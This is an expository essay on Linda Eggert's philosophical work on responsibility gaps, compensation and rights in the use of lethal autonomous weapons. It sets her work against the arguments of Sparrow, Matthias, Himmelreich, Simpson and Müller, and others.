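# Linda Eggert on responsibility gaps and lethal autonomous weapons

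## The argument that no one could be held responsible, 2004 to 2022

Linda Eggert is an assistant professor of philosophy at Stanford who received a doctorate from Oxford in 2021 and then held an Early Career Fellowship there. Eggert's Stanford page lists work on rescue, the defence of others and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Eggert has examined the objection that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody would be responsible when they wrongly kill people. Eggert accepts that such cases may arise but denies that they settle whether using the weapons is wrong.

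### Weapons, responsibility and liability

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps the 2012 definition but drops the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch 2023). The definition is broad, and philosophers who worry about responsibility usually mean something less predictable. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds the condition that some uncertainty remains about whom or what the weapon will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. This condition is meant to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range.

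Moral responsibility requires more than causing something. People don't resent a faulty valve, even if it causes a death. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes responsibility as something a person acquires through what she has done, and which permits others to react to her in certain ways, such as blaming her or demanding an explanation. Answerability means being open to that demand for an explanation, and a person can be answerable for a decision without deserving blame for it. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a wrongful harm for which no person or machine can fairly bear moral responsibility.

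Liability to punishment is easily confused with liability to compensation. To be a fit target of punishment, someone must be culpable and therefore morally responsible. Someone is liable to compensation if she owes a remedy to a person who suffered harm, and Eggert holds that this does not require moral responsibility. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Müller (2016) give the example of a company whose malaria drug makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even if it was right to sell the drug.

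### Machines that learn

The phrase "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, described the problem for learning machines in general. He starts from the familiar condition that a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Operators of ordinary machines easily meet this condition. The manual describes what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes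 to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society then absorbs the cost.

Now suppose the vehicle learns. It photographs each stretch of ground it crosses, stores the picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child.

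He ties the loss of control to particular programming techniques. Anyone can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system, but what a neural network has learned is spread across numerical weights, so its makers can only feed it test cases and watch what comes out. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while already in service, so mistakes are unavoidable. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program, and he describes the programmer as a "creator of software organisms" rather than a coder.

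Matthias dismisses in a footnote the objection that the makers at least know how often the machine errs. The fact that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he writes, is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help with the question of responsibility. Much of the later dispute is about whether he was right.

Matthias thinks it unrealistic to stop using learning machines, and wants moral practice and the law to find a way to deal with the gap instead. For most of the paper he treats moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, which weakens his argument somewhat. A manufacturer's lack of knowledge and control is a good reason not to blame it, but a much weaker reason not to make it pay. Matthias himself mentions taxation and insurance as ways of spreading the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

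### Who should stand trial

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war and argued from it for a prohibition on autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine made no targeting error and bombed them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or perhaps in revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it. His argument runs as follows.

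1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, civilian deaths above all.
2. So if the nature of a weapon typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, using that weapon is wrong.
3. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for the targets it chooses.
4. The commander who sends it into action is not responsible for them either.
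5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. No other candidate remains, so nobody is responsible.
7. Therefore using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow bases the requirement that someone be responsible mainly on respect. He argues that killing enemies when nobody accepts responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives have a claim to know who decided and why. He also argues that if nobody could identify the culprits, prosecuting war crimes would become impossible, and armies would fight knowing this. He accepts that any war involves accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that by their nature typically cause such deaths, and he includes anti-personnel mines among them.

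Programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyers take on the risk. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the original program, so blaming the programmers would eventually resemble blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that miss their target, and Sparrow accepts that the same is true of an officer who uses the autonomous weapons of his day. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it, and the officer would be blamed for decisions she did not control.

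Sparrow considers punishing the machine by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it redress if it turned out to be innocent. But such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain. He compares the weapons he has in mind to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to bear responsibility themselves. An army could stipulate that the commanding officer is responsible, but this would be unfair to the officer, while holding no one responsible would wrong the people killed. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack, an early version of what later writers call meaningful human control, would help only for a time, because faster combat and vulnerable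 radio links give armies reasons to remove the person.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, so it does not cover many of the weapons that meet the American definition. He himself holds that a commander remains responsible for what a merely unpredictable weapon does. He also concedes in a note that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance by assisting it. This makes the step from "the machine decided" to "nobody else is responsible" less secure than the main text suggests. The argument nonetheless spread beyond philosophy. Simpson and Müller point out that Human Rights Watch credited it in a 2012 report against killer robots.

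The argument combines a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim is that with some weapons nobody is responsible for the wrongful deaths, though this is factual only in a loose sense, since it depends on when it is fair to hold someone responsible. The moral claim is that if nobody is responsible, using the weapons is wrong. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Lightning also kills people without anyone being responsible, so Sparrow's argument requires that a killing by a machine for which nobody is responsible be worse than a death by lightning, and bad enough to rule out the weapon whatever its advantages. Eggert's reply addresses the moral claim, which Eggert calls the Accountability Condition.

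### How much a commander controls

Himmelreich disputes the factual claim. In his version of the case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets. Himmelreich holds that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if without that order it would occur in none of them. By this definition, the commander does not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in similar situations the drone might have picked another target or held its fire. The commander does control the looser outcome that some targets are bombed or none are. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and he thinks control over it can ground responsibility for taking the risk.

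Himmelreich denies that the commander is responsible for this particular bombing as such, though many people will want to go that far. He argues that three claims cannot all be true: that she is responsible for this bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she has no control over this bombing. He rejects the first. To make that easier to accept, he describes a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but he is still plainly responsible. It also doesn't matter that the commander hoped for a different result. If the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt and both the climber and a ranger die, she has to answer for the decision, whether or not she deserves blame. And commanders can foresee that a weapon will sometimes err, because everyone knows that no soldier or machine distinguishes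 targets perfectly.

Himmelreich and Sparrow may be closer than they look. "Some targets are bombed or none are" is true whenever the commander deploys the drone, so controlling that outcome seems to amount to controlling whether to deploy, and Sparrow never denied that commanders control that. Himmelreich adds that this control is enough for responsibility, a claim Matthias dismissed in his footnote about lifts. It does seem enough for answerability, but Sparrow asked whom to put on trial. Himmelreich says that a reckless or negligent commander is blameworthy and leaves other cases open. If a careful commander deploys a well-tested weapon and it kills the wrong people, perhaps nobody can be punished, even though somebody can be questioned.

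He also has doubts about the moral claim and grants it only for the sake of argument. On his definition, a gap exists only when an agent that can act but cannot be morally responsible does something for which nobody is responsible, and a human who did the same would be responsible. Killings by animals also fit this definition, and he admits that this raises the question of why gaps should be a moral problem at all.

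### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller defend the use of some autonomous weapons, but they do not base their defence on the total number of lives saved. Like Sparrow, they assume that benefiting some people does not by itself justify harming others.

Simpson and Müller draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is responsible for the killings committed by children his group abducted and armed. It is negligent to entrust a lethal task to someone who isn't competent to do it, and also to deploy a machine that is only almost competent. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap when a weapon is reliable enough that deploying it isn't negligent, though they describe it as a gap in blame.

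They reason from the example of a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if it collapses in rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because building for such rain would have wasted resources needed elsewhere. A system's "tolerance level" is their term for how reliable it ought to be. A robot that attacked one non-combatant for every hundred combatants might conceivably meet its tolerance level, and then nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths.

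They ask whether such a standard could ever be acceptable to the people at risk. Building on an example from the philosopher James Lenman, they compare ways of reducing a danger to 20 million people.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Risk shifted onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
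| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it is objectionable because a million people face five times their former risk for the sake of others. Under the unequal reduction, some people gain more than others and nobody loses. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can reduce risk in this unequal way. One side's soldiers leave the battlefield, and the other side's non-combatants face less danger than an all-human army would have posed to them. They think non-combatants could reasonably accept the weapons, even though some deaths will be nobody's fault, provided the weapons reduce the risk to them in this way and the remaining risk is as low as technology allows.

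If this is right, the moral claim in Sparrow's argument is false, though it is unclear how many weapons would qualify. Simpson and Müller expect the conditions to hold most clearly in air combat, under water and in nearly uninhabited areas, and they report that experts disagree about whether robots would generally put civilians at less risk than soldiers do. Although their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban," they concede that weapons which spare one's own troops may make war more likely, so civilians could be worse off overall even if each operation were safer for them.

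By 2022 philosophers and lawyers disagreed about whether autonomous weapons created a responsibility gap, whether such gaps were new, and how to close them. Those who saw an autonomous weapon as a tool that carries out delayed human decisions tended to deny that there was a gap, while those who compared it to a soldier with some discretion tended to find one. Patrick Taylor Smith held that gaps occur but are nothing new, since human armies already cause deaths for which nobody answers. Sven Nyholm proposed treating the machine as a junior partner whose human supervisors remain responsible. Others looked to legal arrangements, such as strict liability (liability without fault) or having users accept responsibility in advance. Critics replied that such arrangements compensate for the harm but do not close the gap, because they leave the wish to punish unsatisfied. John Danaher had named this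 problem the "retribution gap" in 2016, arguing that people look for a culprit after a wrongful death and that a robot leaves them without a suitable one.

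## Eggert's 2023 answer to the responsibility gap argument

Eggert's *Autonomised harming* (2023) answers Sparrow and covers self-driving cars as well as weapons. Eggert calls harm "autonomised" when an algorithm rather than a person decides whether to harm someone, and whom. Eggert sorts earlier views on responsibility for such harm into three main positions. Sparrow and Matthias say there is a gap. Simpson and Müller trace the harm back to people who are responsible for it. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing As Killer Robots*, compares autonomous weapons to social institutions. On this view, finding the responsible people is no harder than in other cases where many people act together.

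Eggert thinks all of them assume that autonomised harming is permissible only if someone can be held accountable for it, and calls this assumption the Accountability Condition. That describes Sparrow well but the others less well. Matthias never concluded that people should stop using learning machines, and Simpson and Müller would deploy some weapons knowing that a few of the resulting deaths will be nobody's fault. Sparrow's argument still depends on whether the condition is true.

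The condition can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, it forbids autonomous weapons wherever nobody would be accountable, however many lives they might save. Sparrow's argument depends on this reading. On the loose reading, a lack of accountability is only a pro tanto reason against the weapons, and other reasons can outweigh it. Eggert begins with the strict reading and ends up defending something like the loose one, without explicitly separating the two.

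### Compensation without blame

Eggert supposes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps are as real as Sparrow thinks. When there is a gap, there is nobody to punish, but someone may still owe compensation. Eggert mentions several things besides moral responsibility that can create a duty to repair harm, including having caused it, belonging to a particular community and having benefited from injustice.

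Suppose an autonomous weapon hits a farmhouse and kills a farmer, and nobody was at fault. The army that launched the weapon still caused his death, and its state's citizens belong to the community it was fighting for. Either fact might give his family a claim to compensation. Eggert compares such cases to wrongs whose perpetrators have died or cannot pay. The victims may still have claims to compensation, even though the perpetrators will never provide it. Eggert concludes that responsibility gaps need not trouble us "so long as we are not concerned with punishment".

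This seems right, though Eggert lists possible grounds for compensation without working out which of them apply to weapons. Benefit from injustice fits poorly when an army fighting a just war makes an honest mistake. Causation fits better, but it needs an explanation of why an army that did nothing wrong should pay rather than anyone else. The usual explanation is that whoever imposes a risk for their own purposes should pay for the resulting harm. The law calls this strict liability. Eggert sets it aside in a footnote, which is surprising because it fits the argument so well.

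Compensation also doesn't give the farmer's family an explanation of who decided to attack and why, which Sparrow thought relatives had a claim to know. Himmelreich's account helps because it makes the commander answerable for deploying the weapon. If both arguments succeed, the family can get an explanation from the commander and compensation from the state, and only punishment is missing.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

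The users of an autonomous weapon might also close the gap by agreeing beforehand to take responsibility for whatever harm it does, somewhat as people sign waivers. Eggert calls this the Acceptance View and cites Maximilian Kiener as holding a similar view. Its main purpose would presumably be to settle who has to repair the harm, and a natural reason to choose the users is that they expect to benefit.

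Eggert doubts that benefit is a good enough reason to assign responsibility. Philosophers usually ask beneficiaries to bear a burden when they gained from an injustice, or when nobody is liable and benefit helps to choose among the people who might bear it. Neither condition clearly applies to an army that uses an autonomous weapon because it kills fewer civilians, since that expected benefit may justify using the weapon in the first place. Eggert also leaves open whether anyone has a duty to accept responsibility and whether others could enforce it. Without such a duty, the responsibility gap remains whenever nobody volunteers.

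Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a more demanding proposal in 2022. They want the people who design, develop and deploy a weapon to accept individual moral responsibility, including blame, for effects that nobody could foresee. They call this a "moral gambit" because each person hopes that nothing will go wrong and agrees to take the blame if it does. Armed forces would have to buy systems whose workings people can understand, ensure that decision-makers know the technology well, and audit its use. But Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, which excludes Sparrow's bomber, because with lethal ones people would be gambling with the lives of others.

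Also, accepting blame probably doesn't make a person blameworthy. A man who offers to serve his brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his brother's crime. But a person can take on a debt simply by promising to pay it. Acceptance in advance is therefore most convincing for compensation, where Eggert has already argued that moral responsibility isn't needed.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, raises a practical problem for Taddeo and Blanchard. He imagines Jay, a senior military official who takes the gambit and loses. Jay's responsibility means little if he faces no consequences, and Chomanski expects that he usually wouldn't face any. He cites an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first described the strike as necessary to prevent an attack on its troops and later admitted a tragic mistake, but it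 punished nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report that described American military justice as largely a system of self-policing, in which an accused soldier's commander could veto a prosecution.

Chomanski then worries that accountability, if it did work, would make officials too cautious. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend a new kind of insulin after four months of review, when the average was more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Similarly, a commander who expects to be blamed for accidents but not for leaving a weapon in storage may leave it there even when using it would save lives.

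Chomanski does not think these problems refute the moral gambit, and his evidence about military justice comes mostly from one country. But the Kabul strike also matters for Sparrow's argument. People ordered that strike, so no machine created a responsibility gap, yet nobody faced punishment. A comparison of autonomous weapons with human soldiers should consider how often armies hold soldiers accountable, as well as whether they could.

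### Fault and institutions

According to what Eggert calls the Fault View, someone may be to blame after all. The person who activated the weapon may have been reckless if she knew it might cause harm it shouldn't, or negligent if she didn't know. Eggert credits this view to a comment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but replies that it risks underestimating how far an autonomous system's actions are its own. An algorithm can follow fixed rules and still be hard to predict or control.

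This reply is not very strong. In Himmelreich's example, a killer uses a machine that chooses its victim at random, and he is responsible even though he cannot predict whom it will kill. A 2025 paper from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, also denies that unpredictability rules out moral responsibility. Wood (2024), replying to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, goes further and holds that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows.

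A better objection to the Fault View is Simpson and Müller's point that someone can deploy a sufficiently reliable weapon without being at fault. Someone is therefore at fault for many wrongful deaths but probably not all of them, and Eggert's argument about compensation is needed only for the rest.

Eggert has the same worry about comparing autonomous systems to institutions, and adds that autonomy is a matter of degree. A drone might fly a route its operator chose and then select a target by itself, so a theory of accountability has to distinguish what the drone does under human control from what it does alone.

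An institutional theory can be more flexible than this criticism suggests. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from the US Naval Academy, splits accountability into parts and assigns them to different people. The company that designed a weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career suffers and others face criminal liability. The division is fair if people would agree to it without knowing whether they would be the executive, the general or the young lieutenant. This approach is attractive for deciding who pays compensation but less so for criminal liability, because it assigns accountability on grounds of fairness and effectiveness rather than direct moral responsibility. It could therefore recommend punishing someone who isn't culpable, which Eggert's account of punishment rules out.

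### The value of putting wrongs right

Eggert argues that accountability still matters even if victims can receive compensation when nobody is to blame. Putting wrongs right has moral value in itself, so the ability to do it is worth protecting, a claim Eggert calls the Rectificatory Imperative. These wrongs include harm to innocent people from attacks that were justified overall. If autonomous weapons make some ways of putting wrongs right unavailable, that counts against using them.

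Compensation from someone who isn't responsible for a harm does not fully replace compensation from someone who is. Suppose a drunk driver kills a man, and either the driver pays the family or he disappears and a public fund pays them. The family gets the same amount either way, but it seems better that the driver pays. Eggert says more generally that a world where duties to repair harm rest on responsible agency is "in better moral order" than one where they rest on something like the ability to pay.

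Eggert considers the objection that this resembles the sale of indulgences, which Christians once bought from the church to reduce the punishment for their sins. An army might similarly arrange to compensate its victims later so that it may harm them now. Eggert replies that, under the Rectificatory Imperative, the prospect of compensation does not make it any more permissible to violate someone's rights. It is just better, other things being equal, if people can put a wrong right.

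The reply defends the Rectificatory Imperative, but it makes the strict Accountability Condition harder to accept. Under that condition, arranging for accountability can make a forbidden use of a weapon permissible, which is close to the problem raised in the objection. A defender of the condition could answer that it concerns the decision to deploy a type of weapon, whereas indulgences concern particular wrongs. Eggert doesn't pursue this answer and turns to how much accountability matters compared with other things.

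### Fewer deaths or more accountability

Autonomous weapons might cause less wrongful harm than soldiers do while leaving nobody accountable for the harm that remains. Eggert calls the resulting choice the Reduction/Rectification Conflict. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers that are not from Eggert's paper, suppose that soldiers would cause 100 wrongful deaths in a campaign, for which courts could punish the culprits and order compensation. Autonomous weapons would cause 40 wrongful deaths in the same campaign, but nobody would be accountable for any of them.

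Someone who prefers the soldiers accepts 60 more deaths in exchange for accountability. Eggert calls such a preference "fetishistic" for two reasons. First, it treats people as means, since it would have some of them harmed, and others made to answer for it, for the sake of moral balance. Second, it seems incoherent. It matters whether a death is wrongful because people have rights, above all the right not to be killed, so it makes little sense to let more people die so that their deaths are wrongs somebody can answer for.

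If both campaigns would cause 40 wrongful deaths, preserving accountability no longer requires additional deaths, so the Rectificatory Imperative favours using soldiers. This is why Eggert regards the loss of accountability as a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons.

Eggert's position on a choice between 41 deaths and 40 is less clear. The charge of fetishism seems to apply to any preference for more harm, in which case accountability could matter only when the harms are equal. But Eggert writes that the possibility of putting wrongs right might in principle outweigh other considerations, and that its weight may vary from case to case. Eggert thinks preventing rights violations should be the ultimate concern, but expressly leaves open how to weigh these considerations in general and sets aside cases where fewer people suffer more serious harm.

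Eggert raises a further complication that death tolls don't show, which is that different people may die. The 40 people who die in the autonomous campaign need not be among the 100 who would have died in a campaign fought by soldiers. If ten of them would have survived that campaign, using autonomous weapons saves 70 people, but ten others die. Eggert thinks that more control over who is harmed may be welcome in war if it directs danger away from the innocent, but finds the question harder for self-driving cars, which might save drunk drivers and kill bystanders.

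Eggert describes the less harmful option as one without accountability "however defined". But if the argument about compensation is correct, the families of the 40 may still have claims to compensation, so the real choice should usually be less stark. On the other hand, 40 may be too low. Sparrow argued that armies would fight differently if they knew that nobody could prosecute them, and if he is right, the autonomous campaign might cause 70 deaths rather than 40. Those extra deaths would count against the weapons even if accountability had no value in itself.

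### The problem of punishment

Eggert sets punishment aside in her argument about compensation, but Sparrow asked who should stand trial for bombing soldiers who were trying to surrender. Paying the soldiers' families doesn't answer that question. If a human pilot had done the same thing, few people would think compensation was enough.

The Reduction/Rectification Conflict gives Eggert a better answer. Even if nobody can be punished for the bombing, it would be strange to choose a way of fighting that leads to more massacres because it also leads to trials. This argument applies to punishment as much as compensation, so Eggert's case against the strict Accountability Condition depends mostly on it. Sparrow could reply that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility is disrespectful, however few die. Eggert has a related objection to letting machines without moral receptiveness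 decide whom to kill, but that objection would still apply if someone were accountable afterwards.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, treats the lack of punishment as a problem in its own right. He expects that as robots spread and cause more harm, people will look for culprits who don't exist, and he argues that this retribution gap is much harder to fix than gaps in legal liability. People may look for scapegoats, manufacturers may encourage them to blame the robots, and trust in the rule of law may suffer if the wish to punish is repeatedly frustrated.

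Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people assign responsibility in a case based on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and analysed the answers of 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. In the story, a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. In half of the versions the pilot was a human, Woods, and in the rest it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

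Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives these differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI |
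|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Even so, the AI pilot's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall and in the United States and Germany. In Japan, it did not differ significantly from the midpoint. This counts against Sparrow's expectation that people would balk at holding a machine morally responsible. Participants still held the general less responsible for sending the AI than they held the human pilot for dropping the bomb. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the versions, though a study of this size could miss a small one.

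Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis seems to be correct, but their experiment supports only part of it. Participants assigned responsibility where Sparrow thinks nobody deserves it. But Kneer and Christen didn't ask whether participants wanted to punish anyone, and a person can rate a general as highly responsible while wanting only an apology or an explanation from him. They also note that they used a single scenario and that all three countries in the study are rich, educated, industrialised democracies.

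Findings like these suggest that when armies use autonomous weapons, people will blame somebody, will put some of the blame on the machine, and may blame a commander less than they would have blamed a human pilot. The findings can't show that anyone deserves to be punished. Many participants held EMEX2 morally responsible, but Kneer and Christen do not infer that it was. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, similarly criticises the retribution gap argument for inferring that retribution is justified from the fact that people want it.

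How much attitudes matter also depends on what responsibility is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that much of the dispute about gaps depends on the significance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible partly consists in being a fitting target of such attitudes, studying them may clarify what people mean by responsibility. But a survey would still measure only how common resentment is, and a commander can be widely resented without deserving it.

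The retribution gap matters to Eggert's argument mainly because it could add to the harms of using the weapons. If people who cannot find a culprit punish innocent commanders or lose faith in the courts, those harms should be weighed against the lives saved. They would have to be very serious to outweigh 60 deaths.

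## What Eggert holds is at stake instead

Eggert considers some problems deeper than the loss of accountability. They concern the rights of the people at risk and the kind of agent that decides whether they live, and they would remain even if courts could punish a commander for every wrongful attack.

### Lawful but wrongful killing

Many critics fear that autonomous weapons would break the laws of war, which forbid intentional attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine might mistake a child waving a toy gun for a soldier, and it is hard to see how a program could weigh civilian deaths against the capture of a bridge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin concludes that machines must obey the same laws as human soldiers or not be used in battle. In *Handle With Care* (2022), a discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center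 for Human Rights Policy, Eggert argues that obeying these laws is not enough, because they permit a great deal of wrongful killing.

The main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russian soldiers act lawfully when they kill Ukrainian civilians if the deaths are unintended and count as necessary and proportionate to the military advantage. Whether Russia has any right to that advantage makes no legal difference. Eggert calls this morally absurd, since no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal. Russian soldiers may also lawfully shoot Ukrainian soldiers, who do not lose their right to life by defending their country.

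Eggert thinks there are good reasons for such a law when humans do the fighting. It is often hard to know whose cause is just, and soldiers rarely have the time or information to work out which enemies have a right not to be killed. Some fight under duress and others believe lies, like the Russian soldiers who thought they were freeing Ukrainians from "fascist monsters". It would be unfair to forbid people to defend their lives when they are not to blame for the fight. The law therefore gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill, even though some of those killings are wrong.

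A machine feels no fear, has no life to defend, and can't be innocent or guilty. Eggert infers that the reasons for permitting soldiers to do wrong don't apply to machines, and that a machine's killings may be wrong even when they are lawful.

### Whose excuses count

An officer could object that the machine is only a weapon. Nobody wants a separate law for rifles because rifles can't have excuses, since the person who fires one may have them. Similarly, a deceived officer might launch an autonomous drone sincerely believing that his country's cause is just, without meaning to harm civilians and after judging the expected harm proportionate. Eggert replies that a justification for letting humans inflict such harm does not automatically justify letting machines do so. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the officer's excuses stop counting when he uses an autonomous weapon.

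Part of Eggert's argument survives the objection. If some lawful killings with rifles are wrong, some lawful killings with autonomous weapons will be wrong too, so a government can't show that using a weapon is right by showing that its use is lawful. This is a good answer to the United States, Russia and India, which have resisted a new treaty on the grounds that existing law is sufficient. But it applies to every weapon. To show that machines need stricter rules than soldiers, Eggert has to find a reason for permitting soldiers to kill that does not also apply to officers who send machines.

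Self-defence is the best candidate for an excuse. A conscript in a trench may have to kill or die, while an officer who launches a drone from fifty kilometres away usually has no such excuse and has more time to think. But propaganda influences officers at headquarters as well as conscripts in trenches. Another reason for treating both sides alike doesn't depend on excuses at all. In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out that unequal obligations would make enforcement hopelessly political, weaken compliance and probably increase suffering. This applies to rules for machines too. Eggert's reply therefore supports stricter rules for some uses of autonomous weapons, especially those in which no soldier's life is at risk, but not for all.

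The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus also doubts that every standard objection shows a moral difference between autonomous weapons and established ones. He worries more that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, which might justify stricter rules regardless of what excuses their users have.

In the 2023 paper, Eggert extends the argument from law to morality and concludes that the moral principles for machines must be more restrictive than those for soldiers. This step is weaker than the legal argument, because an excuse frees someone from blame for a wrong act but does not make the act permissible. If a frightened soldier and a machine each kill an innocent person, both killings may be wrong by the same principle, even though only the soldier has an excuse. That difference matters more to legislators, who have to decide what they can fairly prohibit. Eggert's example of self-driving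 cars supports the conclusion better. A driver is allowed to save herself rather than five strangers, but a government that approves software for millions of cars may have to give every citizen's life equal weight.

### A test based on rights

Eggert proposes asking whether an autonomous weapon could spare people who have a moral right not to be harmed. This test is much more demanding than compliance with the laws of war. Distinguishing soldiers from civilians isn't enough, because many soldiers have that right too. An aggressor's weapon would have to spare most of the soldiers resisting the aggression, so it would hardly ever fire. No aggressor would build such a weapon, which suggests the test works better as a standard for judging how armies use weapons than as a specification for engineers.

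One way to put the test into law would be to write separate rules that let autonomous weapons harm only people who are overwhelmingly likely to have lost their right not to be harmed. Eggert admits that this seems unworkable, partly because it is hard to determine who has lost that right or where autonomy begins. Eggert thinks a larger role for human rights law in all armed conflict looks preferable. Human rights law gives more weight to individuals and also covers policing and counterterrorism, where governments may use the same weapons. The existing ban on attacking civilians would stay.

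Human Rights Watch has since examined autonomous weapons under human rights law. One of its concerns is that developers' biases or choice of training data could make a system's decisions discriminatory. Eggert returned to human rights in "Autonomous Weapons System and Human Rights", the opening chapter of David Edmonds's essay collection *AI Morality* (2024).

Eggert suggests that until better law is feasible, states could let autonomous weapons attack only physical property or use only non-lethal force, such as sound waves or lasers that incapacitate people without blinding them. Armed forces already use systems of both kinds. Limiting targets to property would not protect everyone, since tanks usually have people in them. Eggert takes no overall position on a ban in the 2022 paper, but thinks rules are worth having even if nobody should use the weapons, just as laws are worth having for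 wars that nobody should fight.

### Agents without duties

The 2023 paper raises the more basic question of whether a machine can violate anyone's rights. On the usual view, a person's right not to be killed corresponds to other people's duty not to kill her, and someone violates the right by breaching the duty. But a machine has no duties. If an autonomous weapon kills a farmer, and nobody can trace his death to a human who breached a duty, nothing seems to have violated his rights. Eggert calls this problem Agency Without Duties.

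Eggert rejects the view that the farmer was merely unlucky, as if lightning had struck him, because harming people who have a right not to be harmed should have serious consequences, such as a duty to compensate them. She thinks the victim of an autonomous system is neither merely unlucky, like a pedestrian run over by a trolley that the wind set moving, nor wronged in the way a reckless driver wrongs a pedestrian he runs over. This is mostly an appeal to intuition, but the weapon clearly differs from lightning because somebody chose to send it, and so to expose the farmer to the risk.

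Another response is that rights can be violated without any moral agency, as Judith Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights*. On this view, the weapon violated the farmer's rights, and his family has a stronger claim to compensation than the family of someone who died by bad luck. But a falling boulder would then violate the rights of someone it killed, too. Jeff McMahan objects that neither a boulder nor a charging tiger can violate a right, because neither can be under a moral constraint. Eggert suspects that Thomson's view could cover autonomous weapons only by adding a new category of agent, which can breach duties but can't meaningfully fulfil them.

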